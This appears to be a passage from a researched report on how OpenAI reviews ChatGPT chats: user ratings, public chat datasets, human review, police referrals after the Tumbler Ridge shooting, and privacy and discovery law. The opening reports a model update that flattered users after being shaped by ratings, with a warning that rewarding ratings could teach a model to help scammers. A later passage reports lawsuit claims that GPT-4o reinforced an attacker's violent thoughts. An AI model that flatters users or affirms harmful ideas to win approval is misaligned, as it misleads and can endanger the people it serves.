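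OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April, and monitored it over the weekend. Feedback from users was among the signals that helped reveal the problem, though information from users had also helped cause it. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for flattery and to treat personality, reliability and similar traits as possible reasons to block a release, even when its metrics are good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its live comparisons, and in some cases let volunteers try a new version first. These commitments address how the model behaves toward its users, but they don't make ratings more useful for detecting deliberate misuse. A scammer may press thumbs-up for a convincing fake letter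 and thumbs-down for a refusal. If OpenAI rewarded the model for pleasing scammers, it would train the model to help with scams.

### A million chats that anyone can search

Reports and ratings go to OpenAI, but outsiders can read some conversations in public collections. The two best-known collections from before 2025, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, contain about a million conversations each. WildChat's come from people who agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website whose terms allowed its operators to publish visitors' conversations. Visitors tried chatbots from various developers there, so many of the chats aren't with OpenAI's models.

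*WILDVIS* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool, WildVis, for searching a million chats, which are too many to read. Users can search for a phrase and filter the results by details such as language, country, model and whether software has flagged the chat as toxic. A search takes about half a second, compared with 19 minutes for a simple program that goes through the conversations one by one. WildVis can also draw a map in which each dot is a conversation, with those that opened with similar requests placed close together.

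Each WildChat conversation carries a hash, a scrambled version of the user's internet address. The hash hides the address but stays the same from chat to chat, so a researcher can use it to find other conversations that probably came from the same person. Deng and colleagues tried this on a case from an earlier study of journalists. They searched for part of a prompt that asked the chatbot to turn someone else's article into a new one without making the source obvious. They found one conversation, then used its hash to find all 15 conversations from that user in the earlier study.

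They then found a new case by searching for chats that contained redacted personal details and the words "Visa Officer". Several came from one address, whose other conversations suggested that the user worked for an immigration service firm and had pasted in sensitive information about clients. The user had presumably agreed to make these chats public, but the clients had not. Like scam victims, they probably never knew the conversations existed, so they could not report them or object.

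Both cases could contain no offensive words, so a toxicity filter could easily miss them. It could also flag a novelist's murder scene, which isn't misuse. The rate of toxic chats in such a collection is therefore a poor measure of how common misuse is. Any such rate from WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M is also dated, because it describes visitors to particular websites and older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

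The hash can also miscount people. Colleagues in one office may share an address, so the 15 conversations could in principle come from more than one journalist, while a person who moves between home and work may appear as two. A search, like a classifier, finds only what someone thinks to look for. Deng and colleagues intend WildVis for exploring data and forming hypotheses, and leave counting to other methods.

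A collection's contents depend heavily on where its chats came from. WildChat has more creative writing and a distinct group of chats that produce prompts for the image generator Midjourney, while LMSYS-Chat-1M has unusual groups of chats about chemistry. Someone who used only LMSYS-Chat-1M to estimate how often people ask chatbots about chemicals could get a worryingly high number that is weak evidence about ChatGPT.

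### Donated histories and shared links

In newer collections, people donate their existing ChatGPT chats, which avoids the bias of collecting chats through a special website. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) uses the ChatGPT or Gemini histories of 2,626 users in the United States who opted in and were paid. The data cover July to October 2025 and include more than 1.1 million prompts, or about 24 per person per week. That is close to the average of 26 for all ChatGPT users, so the donors don't seem to be unusually heavy users.

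Wang and colleagues studied when people struggle to understand answers about money and health, and did not look for misuse. Because the donors had consented, two researchers could read and label 4,000 of their conversations, with direct identifiers removed, and train a classifier on those labels. In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use, researchers had to test theirs on WildChat instead. In a donation-based study of fraud or self-harm, people could check the labels on the same kind of chats that the classifier would then count.

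A study of donated chats would still need people with something to hide to take part. If one user in 1,000 committed fraud with ChatGPT, a group of 2,626 would include two or three fraudsters, provided that they were as willing as anyone else to sell their histories to researchers, which they probably aren't. People who confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot may also prefer to keep them private, so donated histories could understate distress as well as misuse.

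Other chats became public in the summer of 2025, when conversations that users had shared by link turned up in Google searches, some with personal details. The users had ticked a box that let search engines find the chat, but some had apparently not understood what this meant, and OpenAI soon removed the option. Users who ticked the box had given a form of consent to publication, but they had hardly agreed to have their chats used in a study.

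Shared chats are also a biased sample of misuse. People tend to share what they find useful, funny or impressive, and a scammer gains nothing by publishing a script. OpenAI can block the sharing of flagged chats and disable existing links, so outsiders are less likely to find the chats it recognizes as harmful. Shared links can still reveal a new kind of scam, but a researcher who finds little misuse among them may only be seeing the effect of OpenAI's filters.

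Outsiders may soon be able to ask for better data. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026, so approved researchers will be able to request data on its risks to society (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The new obligations apply from January 2027. The most valuable data for measuring misuse would be a random sample that includes banned accounts, because it would not depend on people choosing to report, rate or donate chats.

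## When do OpenAI's staff read a chat, and when do they tell the police?

Some OpenAI staff review conversations in which a user may be planning to hurt somebody. They can ban the user, and in the most serious cases OpenAI reports the user to law enforcement on its own initiative, which it calls a referral. It made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. In June 2025, it decided not to refer a user who later killed eight people.

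### From a flag to a referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, describes the process. When software flags a conversation or an account, a trained reviewer reads the flagged messages along with the surrounding conversation and looks for patterns in the user's behavior over time. Reviewers work in secure systems, with limited access to information about the user. What happens next depends on their conclusion:

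| Conclusion | What OpenAI does |
|---|---|
| Low risk or no violation | Dismisses the flag or gives it low priority |
| Violation that warrants a ban | Closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop new ones |
| Signs of possible serious harm in the real world | Investigates further, using structured criteria to judge the risk |
| Imminent and credible risk to others | Notifies law enforcement |

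One case can lead to both a ban and a referral. Most bans for violence stay between OpenAI and the user.

If the question about how long someone could be gone before anybody started looking is flagged, a reviewer can dismiss the flag after finding a draft novel above it. But if the earlier messages include Julia's working hours and weeks of jealous remarks about her, the reviewer would presumably ask for a deeper investigation, even if the man never writes what he intends to do.

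OpenAI says trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations, but they can hardly read everything a classifier picks out. At the current volume, software that marked one message in 100,000 as possibly violent would mark about 40,000 a day. Reading them for five minutes each would take more than 400 people working full time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content. Software therefore has to discard or rank most possible cases before staff see them, and its thresholds largely determine whose chats a person reads.

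People also read chats for reasons unrelated to safety. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to show that people read users' prompts, including sensitive ones, to improve OpenAI's models.

### When users may harm themselves

In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, citing "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". Its April 2026 criteria for contacting the police mention only harm to others. ChatGPT gives suicidal users the number of a local crisis line and encourages them to contact a professional or someone close to them. In the most serious cases, it tells them to seek emergency help.

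People may confide in ChatGPT because they expect nobody else to find out. Sophie Rottenberg told it about suicidal thoughts that she hid from her therapist. Her case supports both sides of the argument, because the expectation of privacy may have helped her to speak, but her therapist couldn't respond to thoughts she had shared only with ChatGPT.

When a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parents by email, text message or push notification. Since July 2026, parents also receive an alert if OpenAI closes their child's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI is working on another alert for when it temporarily pauses a teenager's account over repeated talk of violence.

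In April 2026 OpenAI announced a similar feature for adults, which would let users name a trusted contact to be notified when they may need support. By May, OpenAI was listing "connecting people with someone they trust" among its responses to distress. An alert to this contact is less intrusive than a call to the police, because the user agreed to it in advance. But the people who most want to hide their thoughts are the least likely to name a contact.

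Some people are a danger both to others and to themselves. The attacker in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI can contact the police in such cases because of the threat to others.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

Over several days in June 2025, the future attacker described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account, and the company banned it after a human review but did not tell the police. About a dozen employees had discussed the messages, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by The Decoder.

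On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to her former school, where she killed an educational assistant and five students aged 11 to 13 before killing herself. The attack wounded another 27 people, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. When the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had a second account, which had stayed active, and told the police about that too. On 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the previous June's decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, writing that reviewers had considered a referral but "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

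In April, Sam Altman wrote in a letter to the community that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement," as quoted by DW.

By then the parents of a critically wounded girl had sued OpenAI, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in March. Victims' families filed seven more lawsuits in April, and survivors filed another 30 in September, according to The New York Times (2026). On 21 September British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco. The province wants compensation for its costs and a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence. It also says OpenAI refused to give it the attacker's chat history, according to Weichel (2026).

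OpenAI admits that it flagged, reviewed and banned the account but did not tell the police. The plaintiffs allege that safety staff recommended calling the police and that the company's leadership decided only to close the account. OpenAI denies that particular executives were involved in the decision and says the messages did not meet its threshold for referring them to the police.

According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), British Columbia's claim about what the staff advised comes from whistleblowers and the Wall Street Journal's reporting, so the lawsuit and the newspaper don't independently confirm each other. OpenAI's software had found the account and, if the Journal is right, a dozen people discussed its messages. The dispute is about what people decided after reading them.

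The families also point out that OpenAI had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). If that phrase is the name of a category, the software could have applied it to any detailed scenario involving guns. In that case, the label doesn't show that OpenAI knew of a plan, or what reviewers believed after reading the messages.

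Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, reports British Columbia's claim that one phone call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police could have prevented the attack. That is easier to defend than a claim that the call would have prevented it. The police would have had eight months to speak to the attacker and her family, but what they could have done depends partly on how specific her messages were. The South Korean lawyer 정 (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, lists how specific they were among the points that nobody has yet proved, along with who made the decision and whether a report would have stopped her.

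### A lower threshold for contacting the police

OpenAI has since made referrals easier. In August 2025 it said it "may" refer a case if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. In the February 2026 letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without ever telling ChatGPT the target, means and timing. Mental health and behavioral experts now help with difficult cases. By April OpenAI had dropped the word "may" and wrote that it notifies law enforcement when there is an imminent and credible risk.

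A more flexible rule finds more dangerous people but also reports more harmless ones. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 accounts with violent messages, and ten of the users would really attack someone:

| Rule | Users referred | Would attack | Would not attack | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, means and timing all required | 20 | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Flexible criteria | 200 | 8 | 192 | 2 |

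In this example, the flexible rule catches four more attackers but also leads to reports on 176 more people who would never have attacked anyone, or 44 for each extra attacker. Many people would accept 44 short police visits to prevent one killing, but fewer would if each of the 44 had to spend weeks in jail. OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to fill in such a table for its own rules.

O'Leary also wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. But staff now know that the account's owner killed eight people, and this affects how they read her messages. A better test would be to mix her messages with similar ones from users who harmed nobody, and have experts who don't know the outcomes decide which to refer.

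O'Leary wrote 16 days after the attack that OpenAI had worked with the experts "several months ago". If OpenAI was using the new criteria before 10 February, a second review of recent bans for violence might have led it to report the account in time. O'Leary didn't say when the new criteria took effect or whether anyone checked old cases against them.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced measures for earlier stages. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously hurting someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Ending a chat automatically means nobody has to read it. But neither a pause nor a ban warns a possible victim, and both can make it harder for OpenAI to notice if the user becomes more dangerous.

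### What 200 referrals can show

OpenAI disclosed the figure of more than 200 referrals in the same October announcement. It gave no breakdown by place or outcome and no number for an earlier quarter, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out. Readers therefore can't tell from the figure whether the lower threshold has increased referrals, or how often the police found a real danger.

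Police referrals are rare. OpenAI made 200 in three months, about one for every five million of its more than one billion weekly users. It sends far more reports about CSAM, which US law requires it to report. In the first half of 2026, it sent NCMEC about 63,000 every three months, roughly 300 times the number of police referrals.

Even so, OpenAI now seems to approach the police about users' conversations more often than governments ask to see them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* (2026) reports 146 government requests for content in the first half of the year, or 73 per quarter, along with 620 requests for other data and 28 emergency requests. The comparison with referrals is rough, because the two counts cover different periods and one request may cover several accounts.

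OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news stories as examples. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo who is accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son.

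The farmer's detention must have begun around 20 June, so this referral can't be one of the 200 from July to September. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

The objection matters because half a conversation can be misleading. "Yes, do it before the boy wakes up" would sound like part of a murder plan, but it would be harmless if ChatGPT had just suggested hiding a birthday present. In another case, ChatGPT's replies might show that it had encouraged a violent idea, which would matter to a court and might embarrass OpenAI. The company's reviewers look at the surrounding conversation before they decide whether to refer a case, so the police may have less context than the people who contacted them.

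In a Florida case, an officer also described a file that contained a man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). This makes the Brazilian lawyer's claim more believable. The Florida case may also be OpenAI's second example, a cyberstalking case from the same area.

The 25-year-old man began writing to ChatGPT about a breakup in March 2026. He then threatened to kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month, and later threatened her family. OpenAI told the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the county sheriff's office two months of his messages. The officer who read them saw repeated rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting.

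In this case the police could check his ChatGPT messages against other evidence. The woman said he had been harassing her by phone and on social media, and she had kept many of the messages he sent her. He pleaded guilty to three felonies in August and received eight years of probation under a deal that spared him prison. Some of what he told ChatGPT seems to have been false. He claimed to have bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyers said he owned no guns, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*.

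If he made the threat in March, as 박 reports, the sheriff's office received the file long after the end of the month. News reports don't give the date OpenAI contacted the FBI, so it isn't clear who was responsible for the delay. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, which could remove one step from referrals there.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and to update it every six months. The company promises "relevant data" and anonymized examples, but hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans or of chats that ChatGPT ends. The most useful figures would be how many users its staff reviewed for violence, how many they referred to the police, and how many of those the police considered dangerous. It would also help to know how many attackers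 OpenAI had reviewed earlier without referring them.

### The case for a duty to warn

OpenAI may be the only one to learn of a plan to hurt someone before it is carried out, because a user may tell ChatGPT things they would never tell a friend. A friend who hears a threat can ask questions or tell the person's family. If OpenAI's staff read a threat, believe it and tell no one, someone could die.

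According to Smith (2025), Altman argued in July 2025 that conversations with AI should have the same kind of privacy as conversations with a therapist. But a therapist's confidentiality has limits. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. Campus police detained him but let him go, nobody warned her, and he killed her. The Supreme Court of California ruled that when a therapist determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person.

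The comparison with a therapist therefore supports some duty to warn as well as stronger privacy. But it is imperfect, because a therapist knows the patient, can ask what a remark meant, and usually has only a few dozen patients, while an OpenAI reviewer sees text from a stranger, which may be fiction or a false boast. Calling the police also doesn't always save the victim, as the campus police's failure in the 1976 case shows.

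OpenAI decides for itself when to report a threat. In OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, says that cases like Tumbler Ridge show the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A legal requirement would make it harder for a company to stay silent to protect its image. But if the law punished only missed threats, companies would have reason to report almost anyone who wrote something alarming. The police might then receive too many reports to investigate the serious ones properly.

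### False accusations and private speech

A mistaken referral can do lasting damage. If the Brazilian farmer is innocent, he lost 54 days of freedom and contact with his son because of what he typed. If he is guilty, the referral may have saved the boy's life. OpenAI's staff had to decide whether to refer him without knowing which was true. Human review should filter out many of the false flags that classifiers produce when they look for something very rare, but reviewers, like classifiers, can't tell from a chat what a user intends.

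The threat of a police visit may also stop people from seeking help. Someone who has frightening thoughts about hurting a relative, but would never act on them, might stop mentioning them to ChatGPT and so never be advised to see a doctor. There is little evidence on whether this happens. Weekly users have grown from about 700 million to 1.2 billion since OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it may contact the police, so the disclosure didn't drive people away in large numbers. But the people who most need help may still have become more guarded, which user totals wouldn't reveal.

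The August 2025 disclosure drew criticism over privacy. A Futurism story, reposted on Slashdot as *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police*, treated it as an admission buried in a long blog post. When OpenAI described its safeguards against violence eight months later, Harrison Dupré's *Too Little, Too Late*, also in Futurism, criticized the company for doing too little. Both criticisms can be right, because a company can read too many private conversations and still mishandle the dangerous ones.

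A broader objection is that referrals give a private company power over speech that people consider private. OpenAI decides which words its software looks for and what counts as a credible risk, and it hasn't published its structured criteria. Users can appeal a ban, but they may not learn of a referral until the police arrive. Referrals could protect potential victims, but in some countries they could also expose dissidents to persecution, which is a good reason for OpenAI to publish its referrals by country.

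The case for a referral is strongest when a user repeatedly threatens an identifiable person and describes practical steps toward an attack, as the man in Florida did. It is much weaker for a single angry message or a violent story without a real target. The Tumbler Ridge attacker's messages may have fallen between these extremes, but outsiders can't judge that without reading them.

### Does looking for threats create liability?

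정 describes a paradox in which a company that uses software and reviewers to search for dangerous conversations could bear more responsibility than one that never looks and knows nothing. This is because a court may treat the company that searches as being in control of the risk.

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits partly support this. Without the flag, the review and the ban, the plaintiffs couldn't argue that OpenAI knew of the danger and ignored it. A company that wanted only to avoid such claims might search less, or have its software close accounts without anyone reading the chats.

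But not knowing what users wrote wouldn't protect a company from every claim. The plaintiffs also argue that GPT-4o was a defective product whose design led it to accept and reinforce the attacker's violent thoughts instead of challenging them. That argument doesn't depend on whether anyone at OpenAI read the chats. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June 2026, accuses it of failing to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous. A company that had stopped checking chats would also find it harder to convince a court that it had taken reasonable care.

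The law requires OpenAI to report the CSAM it knows about, but not to search for it. OpenAI searches anyway, which shows that a legal duty triggered by knowledge doesn't always stop companies from looking. Threats of violence are harder to judge, because a reviewer can usually recognize an illegal image but can't tell for certain whether somebody will carry out a threat.

It is not yet clear how courts will treat the Tumbler Ridge claims. Lee (2026), in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, says the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles. Although the chats did not meet OpenAI's internal threshold for telling the police, a court may decide that the company set it too high. Altman's apology is not an admission of legal liability.

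정 recommends that companies decide in advance who can approve a report and how to judge whether a threat is specific and imminent, and that they keep a record nobody can change afterwards. Such a record from June 2025 could show whether OpenAI's safety staff recommended calling the police, and who decided not to.

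## What do privacy rules and courts allow?

The man who asks ChatGPT about Julia's working hours might delete the chat the next morning. OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days under its *US privacy policy* (2026), unless it needs them for security, to deal with fraud and abuse, or to comply with the law. It could keep the chat if it had already banned him over it. But if no classifier had flagged the chat, police who asked for it six weeks later would probably get nothing.

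### What users can and can't switch off

OpenAI tells users that it prevents fraud, crime and misuse partly "by monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms". It also trains its models on consumers' chats unless they opt out. Opting out probably doesn't stop OpenAI's software from checking a chat, or its staff from reading one that the software flags, because the monitoring covers "any Content", the opt-out covers only training, and the policy mentions no way to turn monitoring off. However, the policy doesn't explicitly state that monitoring continues after someone opts out.

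Even for training, the opt-out applies only to new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) states that the company also trains on what users share "if you provide feedback", so someone who has opted out but taps thumbs-down may still contribute that conversation.

| Kind of chat | Used for training? | How long OpenAI keeps it |
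|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes it |
| Chat after opting out | No, unless the user gives feedback | Until the user deletes it |
| Temporary Chat | No | Up to 30 days |
| Deleted chat | Possibly, if OpenAI had already removed identifying details and used it | Up to 30 days |
| Business service with zero data retention | Not by default | Not at all, apart from exceptions such as images flagged as possible CSAM |

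OpenAI can keep any of the first four kinds longer for safety or legal reasons. This exception covers Temporary Chats, which suggests that OpenAI checks them for misuse too.

OpenAI handles business data under its contracts with customers, not under its consumer policy. Most business accounts don't have zero data retention, and an employer's administrators can open an employee's chats.

OpenAI also shares data with outside companies that work for it, including providers of "support and safety services". In September 2026 two users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at such companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The leaked Project Lily documents had already shown that people read prompts to improve the models. OpenAI discloses that outside companies process data,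 so the case may depend on whether ordinary users would take this to mean that someone might read their chats.

OpenAI may use data for research after removing identifying details, and it promises not to try to re-identify anyone unless the law requires it. Users need that promise because redacted chats can still reveal people's identities.

The policy allows OpenAI to share personal data with authorities and "industry peers" if it decides, in its "sole discretion", that someone has broken its rules. This would cover a tip to Meta about a scam network. But the sharing must also be legal, and the law differs between Europe and the United States.

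### A lawful basis for reading

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs one of six legal grounds, called lawful bases, for anything it does with personal data. OpenAI's European policy gives these:

| Purpose | Main lawful basis |
|---|---|
| Answering a user's question | Contract with the user |
| Training models | OpenAI's and others' "legitimate interests" |
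| Detecting misuse | A legal obligation, or legitimate interests where there isn't one |
| Alerting a teenager's parents to danger | Someone's "vital interests" |
| Personalizing advertisements | Consent |

A company that relies on legitimate interests must weigh its reasons against the effect on users. If a user objects, the company must stop processing their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. A scammer's objection to fraud checks would presumably fail. A novelist whose murder scenes repeatedly trigger a classifier would have a stronger case, at least against staff reading the whole manuscript.

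The GDPR also requires data minimization, which means collecting and keeping no more personal data than a purpose requires. If OpenAI wants to connect a user's worrying chats from different days, it can more easily justify keeping a short note for a few weeks than keeping the full text for years.

A company may process sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sex life, only under specific exceptions, and legitimate interests isn't one of them. A flag for suicidal intent seems to be health data. The exceptions include explicit consent and protecting the life of someone who is unable to consent. Neither easily covers software that checks every user. OpenAI's European policy doesn't specify which exception the company relies on for such flags.

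In its US privacy policy, OpenAI says it doesn't process sensitive data "for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you". In everyday English, that is hard to reconcile with looking for signs of psychosis. But the wording resembles a test in California's privacy law, so its legal meaning may be narrower.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the DSA's category of very large online search engines, which is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT had passed 120 million by late 2025, but people disagreed about whether a chatbot could count as a search engine, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The Commission described ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that retrieves information, including from the web, and combines it into an answer.

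From January 2027, besides giving approved researchers access to data, OpenAI will have to:

- assess the risks ChatGPT poses to society every year, and before it adds features likely to have a critical effect on them
- submit to independent audits
- set up an internal compliance team
- share data with the authorities

OpenAI says it is preparing to comply with the tougher EU online safety rules, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*. Fines can reach 6 percent of a company's global revenue.

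The risks include illegal content, threats to public security and harm to people's mental well-being, so the assessment should cover users in crisis as well as misuse. They also include harm to fundamental rights such as privacy. OpenAI should therefore have to consider the harm its monitoring does to innocent users as well as the harm it prevents. The DSA also rules out any general obligation to monitor users, so although the Commission can fault OpenAI for doing too little about a particular risk, it can't use the DSA to make the company check every chat.

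### The American law on disclosing messages

In the United States, the main federal limit on passing chats to others is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. *From Prompt to Production*, in Colorado Lawyer, explains that the act generally bars companies that carry or store people's communications from disclosing the contents. Congress passed it partly because it feared that weak privacy would discourage people from using new technology, according to the legal site Lawfare. The act does not limit what a company's own staff may read.

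It has several exceptions. One lets a company report apparent CSAM to NCMEC. Another lets it give messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosing them without delay. If OpenAI believed that the man was about to abduct Julia, this exception would let it send his messages to the police, but would not require it to. The exception would not cover sending them to Julia.

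OpenAI's own test for contacting the police is close to this exception. It requires an imminent and credible risk to others. If the act applies to ChatGPT, OpenAI can loosen that test only so far, because a vague worry that the man might hurt Julia someday may not count as an emergency.

But it isn't settled whether the act applies. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that it does in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*. Courts have long treated what a browser and a website send each other as electronic communications, even though a computer is at the other end, and have treated search queries as the contents of communications. Prompts and answers are much the same. Lawyers on a panel described by the firm Perkins Coie also thought the act probably covers many chatbots.

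However, the act lets the recipient of a message agree to its disclosure, and OpenAI is arguably the recipient of a prompt. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California found that OpenAI had failed to show that the act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). This finding is narrower than a ruling that the act never applies, so OpenAI could still win on this issue in another case.

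### What governments ask for

OpenAI's policy is to give American law enforcement the content of chats only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. OpenAI counted 794 government requests in the first half of 2026. Of these, 620 were for non-content data, such as a user's name or email address, so at most 174, or about a fifth, could have been for what people wrote. These figures don't show how often OpenAI handed over data.

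Pfefferkorn considers the number of requests tiny for a company with so many users. She worries most about warrants for every account that entered a certain prompt. In the first known federal warrant to OpenAI, unsealed in Maine in 2025, investigators sought the account behind a particular prompt and answer. If OpenAI can find one such account, it can presumably find all the accounts that entered the same prompt. A warrant for everyone who asked how long someone could be gone before anybody started looking would cover the man, the lonely person and the novelist.

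Warrants like these could multiply quickly, as they did at Google. After it began answering "geofence" warrants, which cover every phone near a place at a certain time, they grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants it received. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply.

The US Supreme Court ruled on geofence warrants in June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. The decision doesn't mention AI, but the legal publisher Best Lawyers says it weakens the argument that people give up their privacy by typing something into a company's system. A warrant for a known suspect's records is less controversial. The same month, a federal judge in Manhattan refused to block a warrant for the ChatGPT records of a man accused of securities fraud.

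### The New York Times and 20 million chats

Lawsuits between private parties can affect far more users than police requests. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news publishers joined. They wanted ChatGPT's logs so they could show how often it reproduced their articles.

On 13 May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that users had deleted and data that privacy laws gave people a right to erase, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025). Deleting a chat removed it from the user's account, but a copy stayed in separate storage. OpenAI said only a small legal and security team could access this data, and only to meet legal obligations.

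OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved in October. The company still had to keep most of what it had already saved, but not chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or Britain, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). Some chats that Americans deleted that summer may therefore still exist.

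The publishers also asked to examine chats, first 1.4 billion of them, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, and later 20 million. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the 20 million as a random sample of consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered to search the sample for text from Times articles and hand over only the matches, along with general statistics on how people used ChatGPT, but the Times refused.

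OpenAI said that 99.99 percent of the chats had nothing to do with the case, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. If so, only about 2,000 of the 20 million chats the publishers would receive were relevant. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang disagreed, because chats that copy none of the publishers' articles can still be evidence of whether OpenAI's use of those articles was fair. There is also a statistical argument for the full sample, because without it the publishers could not have estimated how much copying OpenAI's search had missed.

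Wang called users' privacy concerns "sincere" but "only one factor", according to the trade publication Press Gazette. OpenAI appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, who upheld the order. He considered three safeguards sufficient: the reduction to 20 million chats, the removal of identifying details, and a court order limiting who could see the chats. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* also quotes Stein's view that users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, unlike people whose phone calls are secretly recorded.

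OpenAI has complied, according to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The publishers' outside lawyers and technical consultants can read the chats, but their journalists can't. Stein's point about voluntary disclosure is the weakest part of the reasoning, because someone who confided in a chatbot in 2023 did not choose to share that conversation with a newspaper's lawyers.

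Sampling limits the risk to each user. OpenAI keeps "tens of billions" of consumer logs. If it drew the sample from 40 billion, each chat had a one in 2,000 chance of being included, and someone with 200 chats had about a 10 percent chance of having at least one included.

The dispute also drew attention to how much OpenAI stores. "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data," Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. A court can't order a company to hand over chats it no longer has. But deleting everything quickly would make it harder to investigate a scam network or explain a mistaken ban.

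In November 2025 OpenAI said it was developing encryption that would prevent even the company from reading chats. Automated systems would still look for safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small team of human reviewers. This would bring OpenAI closer to enforcing its rules without reading chats, though reviewers would still see some.

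In July 2026 the publishers in the copyright case asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). They accuse it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's output for their articles (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In early November the two sides were still waiting for a ruling that could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

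### Publishing the Tumbler Ridge chats

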